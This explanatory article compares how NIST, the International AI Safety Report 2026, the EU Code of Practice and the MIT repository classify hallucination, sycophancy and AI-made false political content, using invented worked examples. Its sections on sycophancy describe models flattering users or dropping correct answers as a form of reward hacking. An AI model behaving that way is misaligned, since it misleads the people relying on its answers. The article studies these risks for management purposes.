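# Hallucination, sycophancy and deliberate false content as objective risks in the standard AI risk framework

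## Risk, and how the standard AI framework handles it

AI risk management means finding out how an AI system could cause harm, estimating how likely and how serious the harm is, and deciding what to do about it. Standards bodies, companies and governments adopted the method from product safety and engineering, where it was used long before modern AI. They now apply it to general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. This includes the chatbots that people consult for work, study and everyday questions.

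The standard AI risk framework treats hallucination, sycophancy and deliberate false political content as hazards that people can name, measure and reduce. Hallucination is output that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its source material, when nobody asked for a falsehood. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or yield to a user more than the facts or good judgement warrant. Deliberate false political content is false or misleading material that people produce with AI to mislead voters.

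### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers cut a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, usually billions of them, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. (This lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole body of text.) After "The capital of Australia is", a well-trained model puts most of the probability on "Canberra" and a little on "Sydney", because people sometimes write that too. To produce an answer, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

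A model at this stage will continue any text, which makes it a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations. They then apply preference training, in which people, or models that imitate them, compare answers. The developers adjust the model to make the kinds of answers that were rated higher more likely. Many also train it on problems whose answers a program can check, as in mathematics and coding.

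### Hazard, exposure, harm and risk

The vocabulary of risk comes from documents such as ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that two international standards organisations wrote for people who draft safety standards. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Exposure means that people, property or the environment are within the hazard's reach. A frayed cable in a locked cupboard is a hazard, but nobody is exposed to it. Similarly, a made-up drug dose is a hazard as soon as the model writes it. Exposure begins when a patient reads it, and harm follows only if somebody takes the dose and it makes them ill.

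Likelihood is the probability that the harm occurs. According to ISO/IEC, it depends on exposure, on whether an event that can cause harm occurs, and on the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm afterwards. A patient who checks with a pharmacist lowers the likelihood even though the model stays the same. Severity is how bad the harm would be. Regulators often grade it in steps. For example, a risk lexicon from OPSS, the UK's product-safety regulator, describes EU guidelines with four categories, based on factors such as whether an injured person can recover.

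The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, defines risk in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The rate of bad output therefore measures only part of the risk. A model that invents drug doses is far more dangerous than one that invents the release dates of old films, even if both do so equally often.

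The definitions differ in ways that matter for AI. A voter who stays at home because a fake message gave the wrong polling date has suffered no damage to health or property, so the case fits awkwardly under the ISO/IEC definition of harm. It fits easily under NIST's definition, which also counts harm to groups, communities, organisations and society. ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk in organisations, defines risk more broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include good surprises. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) compare the two traditions and give priority to the safety tradition for the most advanced AI, because the aim there is to protect people.

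For product safety, ISO/IEC require drafters of standards to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. Asking an image generator for a fake photograph of a political candidate fits this definition because such requests are highly predictable.

### The management cycle and NIST's four functions

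Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to put a chatbot on its website. It first decides what the chatbot is for, who will use it and how much risk the company will accept. It then identifies hazards, such as the chatbot inventing a dose or agreeing with a customer who has misread a label. Next it analyses each hazard. Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, distinguish identification, which finds the sources of harm, from analysis, which evaluates how likely and how severe the harm is. The company then compares its estimate with the limit it set at the start. ISO/IEC call a risk below the limit tolerable and define safety as freedom from intolerable risk, so a safe chatbot can still carry some risk.

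If the risk is too high, the company reduces it and assesses it again. ISO/IEC rank three ways to reduce risk. The first is design, such as building a chatbot with no dosage function. The second is guards, such as a filter that passes dosage questions to a human pharmacist. The third is information for users, such as the line under a chat window warning that AI can make mistakes. It ranks last because users may not follow it, and ISO/IEC do not allow it to replace the other two. The remaining risk is called residual risk, and the company keeps monitoring it after launch because the model, the customers and their questions all change.

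NIST divides the same work into four functions. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) summarises them: Govern covers policies, roles and responsibilities; Map identifies risks in context; Measure rates the characteristics that make a system trustworthy; and Manage covers decisions to prioritise, avoid, mitigate or accept risks. They correspond to the cycle roughly as follows.

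| Stage of the cycle | Question | NIST function |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Who is responsible, and how much risk is acceptable? | Govern and Map |
| Identify | What could go wrong, and for whom? | Map |
| Analyse | How likely is it, and how bad? | Map for the first estimate, Measure for the tests |
| Judge acceptability | Is this more than the limit allows? | Manage |
| Reduce | What can the organisation change? | Manage |
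| Monitor | Do the earlier answers still hold? | Measure and Manage |

The fit is loose because NIST did not design the functions as a sequence of steps. In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that sets out the functions, Govern applies throughout the other three, and organisations can perform the functions in any order and select the parts that suit them. NIST expects most users to start with Map once they have governance in place.

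The treatment of hallucination, sycophancy and false content depends mostly on the Measure function. An organisation that has completed it should have "objective, repeatable, or scalable" processes for test, evaluation, verification and validation, which together check that a system works as it should. The adjectives describe the testing, and NIST joins them with "or", so on a literal reading a process that is repeatable but not scalable would be enough. The organisation should also test under conditions similar to real use, report how uncertain its measurements are, and document the risks that it will not or cannot measure. NIST adds that failure to measure a risk properly does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

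NIST leaves organisations to decide how much risk to accept, subject to any law or sector rules that apply to them. It calls this limit risk tolerance. In an outline for a proposed testing standard, NIST warns that AI evaluation results will often show tendencies or likelihoods rather than definite measures, so tests can't be expected to give a clear pass or fail. Someone testing a chatbot, for example, usually has to report how often it went wrong on a particular set of questions.

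The framework is voluntary. NIST released it on 26 January 2023 and added a profile for generative AI in July 2024, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page says the framework is being revised. Part of the revision is political. According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that an executive order of September 2026 told US agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "AI". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last edited that month, still lists the framework under its old name.

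Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI risk standards date from a time when an AI system did one job, such as screening loan applications. The first stage of the cycle is to define what the system is for, which is difficult for a general-purpose chatbot because it can be used for nearly anything.

### From a false answer to a loss

An example with invented figures shows how the parts of a risk fit together. A chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers a day. Of these, 2% are false, which makes 20,000. Users act on 5% of the false answers, or 1,000, and 1% of those actions cause somebody a loss:

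1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 10 losses a day

A laboratory can measure the 2% by putting a set of questions to the model, marking each response against a reference answer (the ground truth) and counting the errors. The million comes from the operator's records. The 5% and the 1% depend on whether users believe the answer, whether they check it, and what they were going to do with it. No test of the model alone can measure those two figures, and the developer may be badly placed to find them because, as NIST observes, organisations that develop a system often lack information about how others may use it.

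The 2% error rate is itself uncertain. If it came from 20 errors in a test of 1,000 questions, the usual 95% range for the true rate is about 1.3% to 3.1%, which means about 6.5 to 15 losses a day. That range accounts only for chance in sampling the test questions, not for the possibility that they differ from the ones real users ask. *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this wider problem the "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. If the chatbot gets 4% of real questions wrong, the daily losses double from ten to 20.

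A change in the error rate can also change how often users act on false answers. Suppose the developer halves the error rate to 1%. If users behave as before, losses drop to five a day. But users may well notice that the chatbot has improved and stop checking its answers. If they now act on 10% of false answers, losses return to ten a day, even though the laboratory would correctly report that the model makes half as many errors.

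The calculation so far leaves out severity. Ten losses of £5 count the same as ten of £50,000, so a full estimate has to weight each loss by its size. An average can also mislead, because false answers about medicines may be rare and still cause most of the damage.

Much of this also applies to sycophancy and deliberate false content, though the division between what a laboratory can measure and what depends on users is different. A laboratory can measure how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects, but this reveals little about what the user does next. With deliberate false political content, the chain of events begins with a person who wants to deceive. A laboratory can find out whether a model will write a fake statement by a candidate on request, but not how many people will ask for one or how many voters will see and believe it.

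### Three meanings of "objective"

Treating a risk as objective means treating it as a fact about a system and its use that agreed tests can establish, no matter who runs them. "Objective" can mean three separate things, and a risk may be objective in one sense but not in the others.

One claim is that whether an answer is false, and how much harm it causes, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If a chatbot cites a court judgment, the court either issued that judgment or did not. Similarly, there is a true number of people who lost money today because of a false answer, even if nobody will ever know it.

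A different claim is that different assessors reach the same result, as when two laboratories test the same model with the same method and report the same error rate, within the margin that chance allows. Such agreement is distinct from there being a fact of the matter. Two assessors may agree because both used the same faulty answer key, or disagree about a question that has a true answer because the evidence is thin. The definition of accuracy that NIST takes from an ISO/IEC specification covers both ideas, since it refers to closeness to "the true values or the values accepted as being true".

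The standards bring in values at certain points, which counts against the remaining claim, that somebody could define a risk, measure it and decide whether it is too high without appealing to what people care about. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context based on "the current values of society". NIST calls for human judgement in choosing metrics and thresholds, and notes that analysis can reveal a trade-off between two desirable properties of a system without settling how to resolve it. In the invented example, two regulators could agree on every figure, including the ten losses a day, and still disagree about whether the chatbot should stay online, because one of them gives more weight to the 980,000 correct answers.

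## Where the main frameworks place the three risks

An organisation that manages AI risk usually starts from somebody else's list of hazards. A pharmacy chain working through NIST's list would find hallucination under its own heading but might overlook sycophancy, which has none. The choice of list also affects what the chain does next, because some lists treat a false answer as a risk in itself and others treat it as a possible cause of a larger one.

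NIST's list is part of its voluntary profile for generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, from help with weapons to breaches of copyright. The items include both types of output, such as confabulation, and types of harm, such as environmental impacts.

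The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks by how they arise into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use is deliberately using AI to cause harm. A malfunction occurs when a system fails to work as its developer or user intended. Systemic risks result from widespread use of AI across society and the economy. The report warns that the categories overlap and don't cover everything.

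A voluntary code helps companies show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the code, which came out on 10 July 2025. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. That chapter's appendices, in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), separate systemic risks from their sources, which are factors that might give rise to such a risk alone or in combination. EU law uses "systemic risk" in its own sense, to mean a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

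The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of well over a thousand risks that researchers collected from existing classifications. It sorts each risk by cause and by subject. The causal categories record whether a human, an AI system or something else causes the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The seven subject domains include misinformation, malicious actors, and human-computer interaction. Because the database compiles earlier lists, an entry is evidence that somebody has described a risk, not that the risk is common or serious.

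### Hallucination as an output, a failure and a source of risk

All four frameworks include hallucination. NIST calls it confabulation and defines it as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. The definition also covers output that departs from the user's prompt or contradicts the model's earlier statements in the same conversation. The glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines hallucination as "inaccurate or misleading information" that a model or system presents as factual. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

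The definitions would still produce different counts. Suppose a chatbot summarises a drug leaflet in sentences that are all true, but leaves out the most dangerous side effect. The summary is misleading, so it fits the glossary's wording, but it is debatable whether it is "erroneous or false". The report's examples also include outdated information about events, so an election date that was correct until the government moved the election would count.

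The report classifies hallucination as a malfunction, specifically a reliability problem. Documented cases include legal briefs that cite non-existent precedents and a chatbot that invented a reduced fare for bereaved passengers. Hallucination also appears among the systemic risks, in a passage on human autonomy, because many small errors can lower the quality of the information people use to make decisions. A malfunction can thus become part of a systemic risk when millions of people receive similar errors.

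The EU code handles this difference by separating sources of risk from risks. Appendix 1.3.2 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* lists a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do, and these include a tendency to "hallucinate", to produce misinformation or to obscure sources of information. This makes hallucination a source of risk, much like a hazard in the ISO/IEC vocabulary. Appendix 1.1 lists false content and risks to democratic processes among the examples of risks that companies should consider, but neither is among the four "specified" systemic risks in Appendix 1.4, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

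According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, companies must always assess the four specified risks, which include harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks and, in doing so, examine propensities such as hallucination. A company therefore can't ignore hallucination, but it can conclude that hallucination is not a systemic risk in its own model.

In the MIT repository, a false answer that nobody wanted belongs in the misinformation domain, under false or misleading information. Its causal code would be AI, unintentional and post-deployment. It could also reasonably go in another domain, which covers AI systems that lack capability or robustness. A news researcher would probably look for it in the misinformation domain, and an engineer in the other.

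### Sycophancy has no settled place

Sycophancy is not one of NIST's twelve risks and does not appear in any of their definitions. The closest risk is "human-AI configuration", NIST's name for problems in how people and AI systems interact. It covers cases where people treat a system as if it were human, rely on it too much, become emotionally entangled with it, or distrust it without good reason.

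These mostly describe what the person does, whereas sycophancy is something the model does. If a chatbot agrees with a customer who has misread a label, and she checks the label anyway, the model has been sycophantic but she has not over-relied on it. Another customer may trust a blunt chatbot far more than its accuracy justifies. An organisation that tests only for over-reliance could miss the sycophancy in the first case, which matters if the next customer doesn't check the label.

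*International AI Safety Report 2026* names sycophancy in two places. The section on influence and manipulation reports growing evidence that AI systems can have manipulative effects through sycophancy. That section falls under malicious use, although sycophancy can occur without anyone acting maliciously. The report acknowledges that some of the harms in the section are unintentional, so it seems to group them by subject rather than by cause. Sycophancy also appears under human autonomy, a systemic risk, where it is described as answers that reflect a user's stated preferences rather than factual accuracy.

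Sycophancy is missing from the report's table of reliability failures, though it might seem to belong under malfunctions. One difficulty is the definition of a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer *or* user intended. If a user wants to hear that his business plan is brilliant and the system says so, he gets what he wanted, but the developer may have wanted an honest assessment, so whether the system has failed depends on whose intention counts.

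The EU code's appendices don't name sycophancy either. Several entries are close to it, including misalignment with human intent, a tendency to manipulate or deceive, and lack of performance reliability. The examples of risks include public mental health. The lists are explicitly non-exhaustive, so a careful company could add sycophancy, but nothing in them would prompt a less careful one to do so. The MIT repository also has no domain or subdomain named after sycophancy. Its consequences fit best under human-computer interaction, which covers overreliance and loss of human agency.

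*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Amazon researchers, presents a taxonomy that makes sycophancy a subcategory of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a badly specified reward to get a high score without doing what its developers wanted. For example, if developers reward answers that users like, a model can score well by agreeing with users even when they are wrong. The signs of sycophancy it lists include echoing opinions without analysis, taking back a correct statement when the user objects, and giving flattering but inaccurate assessments.

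If sycophancy is classified as over-reliance, the obvious responses are to warn users and inform them better, but if it is classified as reward hacking, the developer has to change what training rewards. Changing the training fits the ISO/IEC ranking, which puts design changes ahead of information for users.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this category. Kumarage and colleagues present their categories as risks of strategic reasoning, yet they accept that their tests cannot distinguish an intentional strategy from a learned statistical association. A model could easily flatter people without any strategy. The category also applies only if the developer wanted accuracy and got agreement by mistake, but the maker of a companion app may want users to keep chatting and find that agreement helps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, multiple studies found that products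 optimised for engagement can foster dependence or reinforce harmful beliefs. A sycophantic model in such an app is working as its maker intended, so it is neither malfunctioning nor hacking its reward.

### Deliberate false political content is easier to place

All four schemes have an obvious category for using AI to deceive voters. NIST's is information integrity, which the profile describes as a lower barrier to producing and spreading content that may not separate fact from opinion or fiction, or that people could use for large misinformation and disinformation campaigns. The category covers accidents as well as deceit, and NIST notes that confabulations can contribute to misinformation. It is also the category most exposed to the White House's instruction to remove references to misinformation from the framework.

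*International AI Safety Report 2026* places deliberate false content under malicious use, mostly in the section on influence and manipulation. It defines manipulation as changing someone's beliefs or behaviour to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. A fake recording made to damage a politician's reputation could also fit in the section on AI-generated content and crime, which includes sabotage for political purposes.

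Of the four risks specified in the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI*, only harmful manipulation overlaps much with false content. It concerns the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, and the targets must be large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The code adds that the capabilities involved could undermine democratic processes. Its listed sources of risk include a model's capability to manipulate, persuade or deceive, and the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse the model.

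However, harmful manipulation only partly overlaps with deliberate false political content. Fake leaflets in a village council election are deliberately false, but they don't target a large population. Conversely, a campaign might send millions of voters only true statements, each chosen to exploit the reader's fears. The code's wording could cover that campaign because deception is only one of the methods it mentions. A company that tests only whether its model will write falsehoods would therefore miss part of the specified risk.

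The MIT repository places deliberate false content in its domain on malicious actors, under disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. It codes the cause as human, intentional and post-deployment. This code differs from the one for hallucination on two of the three points, even if the false sentence is the same.

| Risk | NIST's generative AI profile | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | *Code of Practice for GPAI*, safety chapter | MIT AI Risk Repository |
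|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Confabulation; can also affect information integrity | Malfunction (reliability); also mentioned under human autonomy | A propensity, so a source of risk; false content is an example of a risk | Misinformation; AI, unintentional, post-deployment |
| Sycophancy | No category; nearest is human-AI configuration | Named under influence and manipulation (malicious use) and human autonomy (systemic) | Not named; nearest are misalignment and the tendency to manipulate | No category; nearest is human-computer interaction |
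| Deliberate false political content | Information integrity | Malicious use, mainly influence and manipulation | Harmful manipulation if the scale is large enough; otherwise false content and democratic processes | Malicious actors; human, intentional, post-deployment |

### Can hallucination be specific to the most capable models?

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk raises a further problem for the EU's treatment of hallucination. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they harm, or could foreseeably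 harm, people's health, safety or basic rights, public security, or society at large. Finally, the risk must be able to spread at scale through the products and services that other companies build on the models.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, point out that hallucination fits this definition badly. In research they review, hallucination rates tend to fall as models become larger and newer. One comparison found a rate of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, both now long out of date. If the most advanced models hallucinate least, it is odd to call hallucination a risk specific to advanced capabilities. Yet these models still produce false statements, and far more people may use them.

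Much depends on the word "specific", which Hacker and colleagues show can have three meanings:

- It could mean that less advanced models do not pose that category of risk at all. Hallucination would then fail the test, but so would cyberattacks and disinformation, because older models can help with those too. Hardly any risk would be left.
- It could mean that the level of risk, combining probability and severity, is significantly higher in the most advanced models. Hallucination would qualify only if the harm it causes rises even though the rate falls.
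- It could mean that the risk comes from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if other models have it as well. Producing text is such a capability, so hallucination would qualify easily.

Hacker and colleagues would like the law to be more open, but they conclude that the reading based on the level of risk is correct. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and one of its recitals describes systemic risks as increasing with capability. The EU's guidelines also treat high-impact capabilities as specific to advanced models, not as ordinary text generation. Under this reading, a very serious risk does not count as systemic if old and new models pose it equally.

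The argument for including hallucination is that a lower rate can come with more harm in total. In general form, the earlier calculation of a chatbot's daily losses multiplies the number of answers (*N*), the share that are false (*e*), the share of those that people act on (*a*) and the average loss when they do (*s*):

expected harm = *N* × *e* × *a* × *s*

Progress in AI lowers *e*, but it may raise the other three. *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 700 million, up from 200 million a year earlier. If each person asks as many questions as before, the error rate has to fall by more than 71% to keep the number of false answers from growing. If the rate only halved, from 4% to 2%, and each user asked one question, the number of false answers would rise from 8 million to 14 million.

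Hacker and colleagues emphasise *a*. An advanced model may write a false statement more convincingly and cite plausible but misleading sources, which makes readers more likely to act on it. Arguably, *s* also rises, because people give better models more difficult and consequential work. Few would have trusted an early chatbot to review a contract, for example. A model that rarely makes mistakes may therefore still make serious ones.

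These effects do not support the legal argument equally. If the harm grows because a company puts its chatbot on every new phone, the cause is distribution, and a mediocre model on as many phones might do at least as much damage. The EU code lists specificity to high-impact capabilities as an essential characteristic of systemic risk, and dependence on reach as only a contributing one. More convincing errors and more important tasks are more closely connected to what the model can do. Still, reach and capability are not fully independent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a large increase in commercial deployment to AI systems becoming more reliable.

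So the higher total is plausible, but a hallucination benchmark cannot confirm it because it measures only *e*. Hacker and colleagues see only "a narrow road" to treating hallucination as a systemic risk under the Act. They say the code recognises hallucination as a potential systemic risk, but this is slightly too strong, since Appendix 1.3 calls it a potential source of one. If hallucination does not count as a systemic risk, the Act would mostly not cover it in ordinary chatbots. The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems do cover hallucination, but many typical chatbot uses are not on the list of high-risk activities.

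The link to the most advanced models also creates what the paper calls a moving target. When better models appear, an older one may no longer count as one of the most advanced, even if its users and errors haven't changed. Hacker and colleagues therefore propose deciding whether a risk is systemic separately from which companies should have extra duties, two questions that the Act combines. They would judge whether a risk is systemic by the scale of damage, harm to society beyond the sum of individual losses, irreversibility, and the potential for failures to cascade. Legislators could still limit the extra duties to large models or large companies for practical reasons, without implying that smaller models can't cause widespread harm.

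This would make hallucination easier to include, but the proposed criteria require more judgement than a threshold for computing power. Companies could argue at length about whether false answers have damaged trust in information. The computing threshold is a crude measure of danger, but a company can work out in advance whether a model exceeds it.

### One wrong polling date in every scheme

An invented case involves all three risks. An election is on Tuesday. A voter who believes it is on Thursday asks a chatbot to confirm this, and it does. She posts a picture of the answer online. A campaign worker who knows the correct date sees the post and sends it to thousands of people likely to vote for the other side. Some of them miss the election.

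The chatbot's false date could have two explanations. The model may have had no reliable information about the election, or it may have been able to give the right date but agreed with the user anyway. A developer can investigate by asking the question repeatedly, with and without the mistaken suggestion. If the model gives a wrong date in 3 of 100 neutral attempts and in 40 of 100 attempts that mention Thursday, the suggestion accounts for most of the errors. If it is wrong about equally often both ways, sycophancy explains little. Either way, the answer is a hallucination in the broad sense of a false statement presented as fact when nobody asked for a false one. The same error can therefore be both sycophancy and hallucination.

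Under NIST's profile, the chatbot's answer is confabulation. The voter's failure to check it could come under human-AI configuration, and both her innocent post and the campaign's message affect information integrity. A single incident can therefore fall into three of the twelve categories. None of them covers the model's agreement with the user, so the organisation would have to add its own note to record it.

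Under *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the wrong answer is a malfunction. If the model was being sycophantic, the report's passages on manipulation and autonomy also apply. The campaign's part is harder to classify. The report defines malicious use as using something, such as an AI system, to cause harm intentionally. The campaign worker intends harm, but he has never used the chatbot. He is spreading a picture of an answer that somebody else received in good faith. One can call this malicious use of AI-generated content, but a safeguard that blocks malicious requests would not have prevented it, because nobody made a malicious request.

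The result is less certain under the EU code. The code lists a model's tendency to hallucinate as a source of risk, and the incident involves both false content and democratic processes. But it probably does not meet the description of harmful manipulation. The campaign aims to distort people's behaviour strategically, perhaps on a large enough scale, but the model did little to enable this, since anybody could have typed a message with the wrong date. The message's only advantage is appearing to come from a neutral chatbot, which might make it more believable. It is also difficult to show that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, because an older model could have made the same mistake.

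The EU's Digital Services Act might apply where the AI code does not. It covers online platforms and search engines, and requires those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to civic discourse and elections, whether or not the content comes from AI. Hacker and colleagues explain that these risks include false information about voting procedures from a chatbot built into a very large platform or search engine. The Act is also relevant to a very large social network that carries the campaign's message. It would not cover the original answer if the voter got it from a chatbot outside any such service.

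Under Hacker and colleagues' proposed criteria, one wrong date would usually be too small to count as systemic. They say the same of isolated personal harms, even serious ones, such as the case of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely linked to the murder of children. The assessment would change if the chatbot confirmed wrong dates for many voters across a country. Missed votes are also hard to put right afterwards, which would meet their criterion of irreversibility.

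The MIT repository separates the stages best. It would classify the chatbot's answer as caused by AI, unintentional and post-deployment, in the misinformation domain. The campaign's message would be caused by a human, intentional and post-deployment, in the domain on malicious actors. The repository is weakest on sycophancy, because it treats an outcome as intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and it isn't obvious whether this applies to a model whose training rewarded agreement. The developer did not expect a wrong polling date, but may well have known that the model tended to agree with its users.

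These differences make incident counts hard to compare. One company could record the same case as a single hallucination, another as a hallucination and an act of disinformation, and a third might record nothing because its chatbot received no malicious request. A more useful record would include what the user suggested, what the model answered with and without the suggestion, who passed the answer on, and whether that person knew it was false. People using different frameworks could then categorize the same facts in their own way.

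## Hallucination: what counts and why models do it

A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact counts as a hallucination, whatever its cause, unless somebody asked for a falsehood. An assessor can therefore identify a hallucination by reading the conversation and checking the answer.

Being false and being unsupported are different faults. Suppose the pharmacy chain's chatbot summarises a leaflet that, because of a misprint, gives a drug's maximum dose as 200 mg instead of 400 mg. A summary that repeats 200 mg is false, though faithful to the leaflet. If the summary gives 400 mg instead, it is true but unfaithful, because nothing in the leaflet supports that figure. An assessor needs a medical reference to catch the false figure, but can catch the unfaithful one with the leaflet alone.

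Researchers make a similar distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an intrinsic example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time, although the word in the prompt has only one.

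Outdated answers and reasoning errors also count as hallucinations, but it is useful to record them separately because they need different remedies. A model that gives an out-of-date election date may have reproduced its training text perfectly, in which case a newer source would help but better recall would not. A chatbot that adds up three 200 mg tablets and gets 800 mg may have every fact right and need only a calculator.

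If a user asks a chatbot for a story about a drug that cures ageing, the story is not a hallucination. If the user then asks whether the drug exists and the chatbot says yes, that answer is a hallucination.

Lying, by contrast, means saying something one believes to be false in order to deceive. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, treats the lack of that intent as one of the main differences between AI hallucinations and human misinformation. A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether a model did something like lying. An investigator would need other evidence, such as the model answering correctly except in settings where a false answer brings some advantage.

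### The case for other names

Hallucinating means perceiving something that isn't there, but a language model doesn't perceive anything. NIST uses the term "confabulation," which in psychology means filling a gap in memory with a false account without intending to deceive. This is closer to what happens when a model has no information about someone's birthday but produces a date anyway.

Some researchers use "confabulation" more narrowly than NIST does. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it to mean answering without enough knowledge, so that the answers are arbitrary or contradict each other when somebody repeats the question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Those answers are confabulation in both senses,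 but a model that repeats the same popular misconception every time confabulates only in NIST's sense.

In 2024, the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater called ChatGPT's output bullshit, in the sense defined by another philosopher, Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt's bullshitter pays no attention to the truth, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of it in order to hide it. Frankfurt notes, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that bullshit "need not be false". Hicks and his colleagues distinguish hard bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about what the speaker is up to, from soft bullshit, which requires no such intention. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because if it has no attitudes at all, it has no concern for the truth either.

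A language model produces true and false sentences by the same process. The term "hallucination" misleadingly suggests a fault in a system that normally reports what it sees.

Fisher (2024) raises two objections in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*. Indifference may be a state of mind, in which case a mindless program can't be indifferent. Saying something also normally requires an intention to say it, which is why wind in the trees does not tell anyone to hush. She therefore proposes the term "mindless bullshitting" for answering a factual question without first assessing whether the content is true. The term would not apply to a model that checks its output. In October 2023, she asked ChatGPT about the time John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond, and it described the scene in detail. A month later, it replied that there was no record of this happening.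 Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject all three words in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, as metaphors that do not help people understand the errors.

The main problem with "bullshit" as a term for managing risk is that it describes how a model produces an answer, not whether the answer is wrong. An unchecked statement that Paris is the capital of France would count even though it is true, so counting bullshit would not give an error rate. It is also doubtful that current models are totally indifferent to truth, since Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activity carries signals about whether its answers are accurate.

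### Why training on text produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues, three of the four from OpenAI, explain hallucination in two steps. The first concerns the base model, the model after its first stage of training on a large body of text. The second concerns everything developers do to it afterwards. *Nature* published a revised version of the work in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

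The argument starts with the assumption, favourable to the model, that the training text contains no errors. A model could then avoid errors by always replying "I don't know" or by reciting its training text, but neither would achieve the aim of this stage, which is to match the probabilities of language in general.

To write only valid statements, a model has to give very little probability to invalid ones, and those probabilities can then serve to tell the two apart. Generating valid statements is therefore at least as hard as recognising them. To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues imagine a test that mixes valid statements with an equal number of random false ones. The tester labels a statement "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible false statements, and "error" otherwise. They prove that:

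model's error rate ≥ 2 × (share mislabelled) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the true distribution. Training on text tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

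Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday. With no pattern to use, the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 false dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, and the tester labels them all as errors, including the true one. Because the true date makes up half of the test, half of the test is mislabelled. Here δ is zero, so the formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × ½ − 1/364, or about 99.7%. Picking a date at random gives practically the same error rate.

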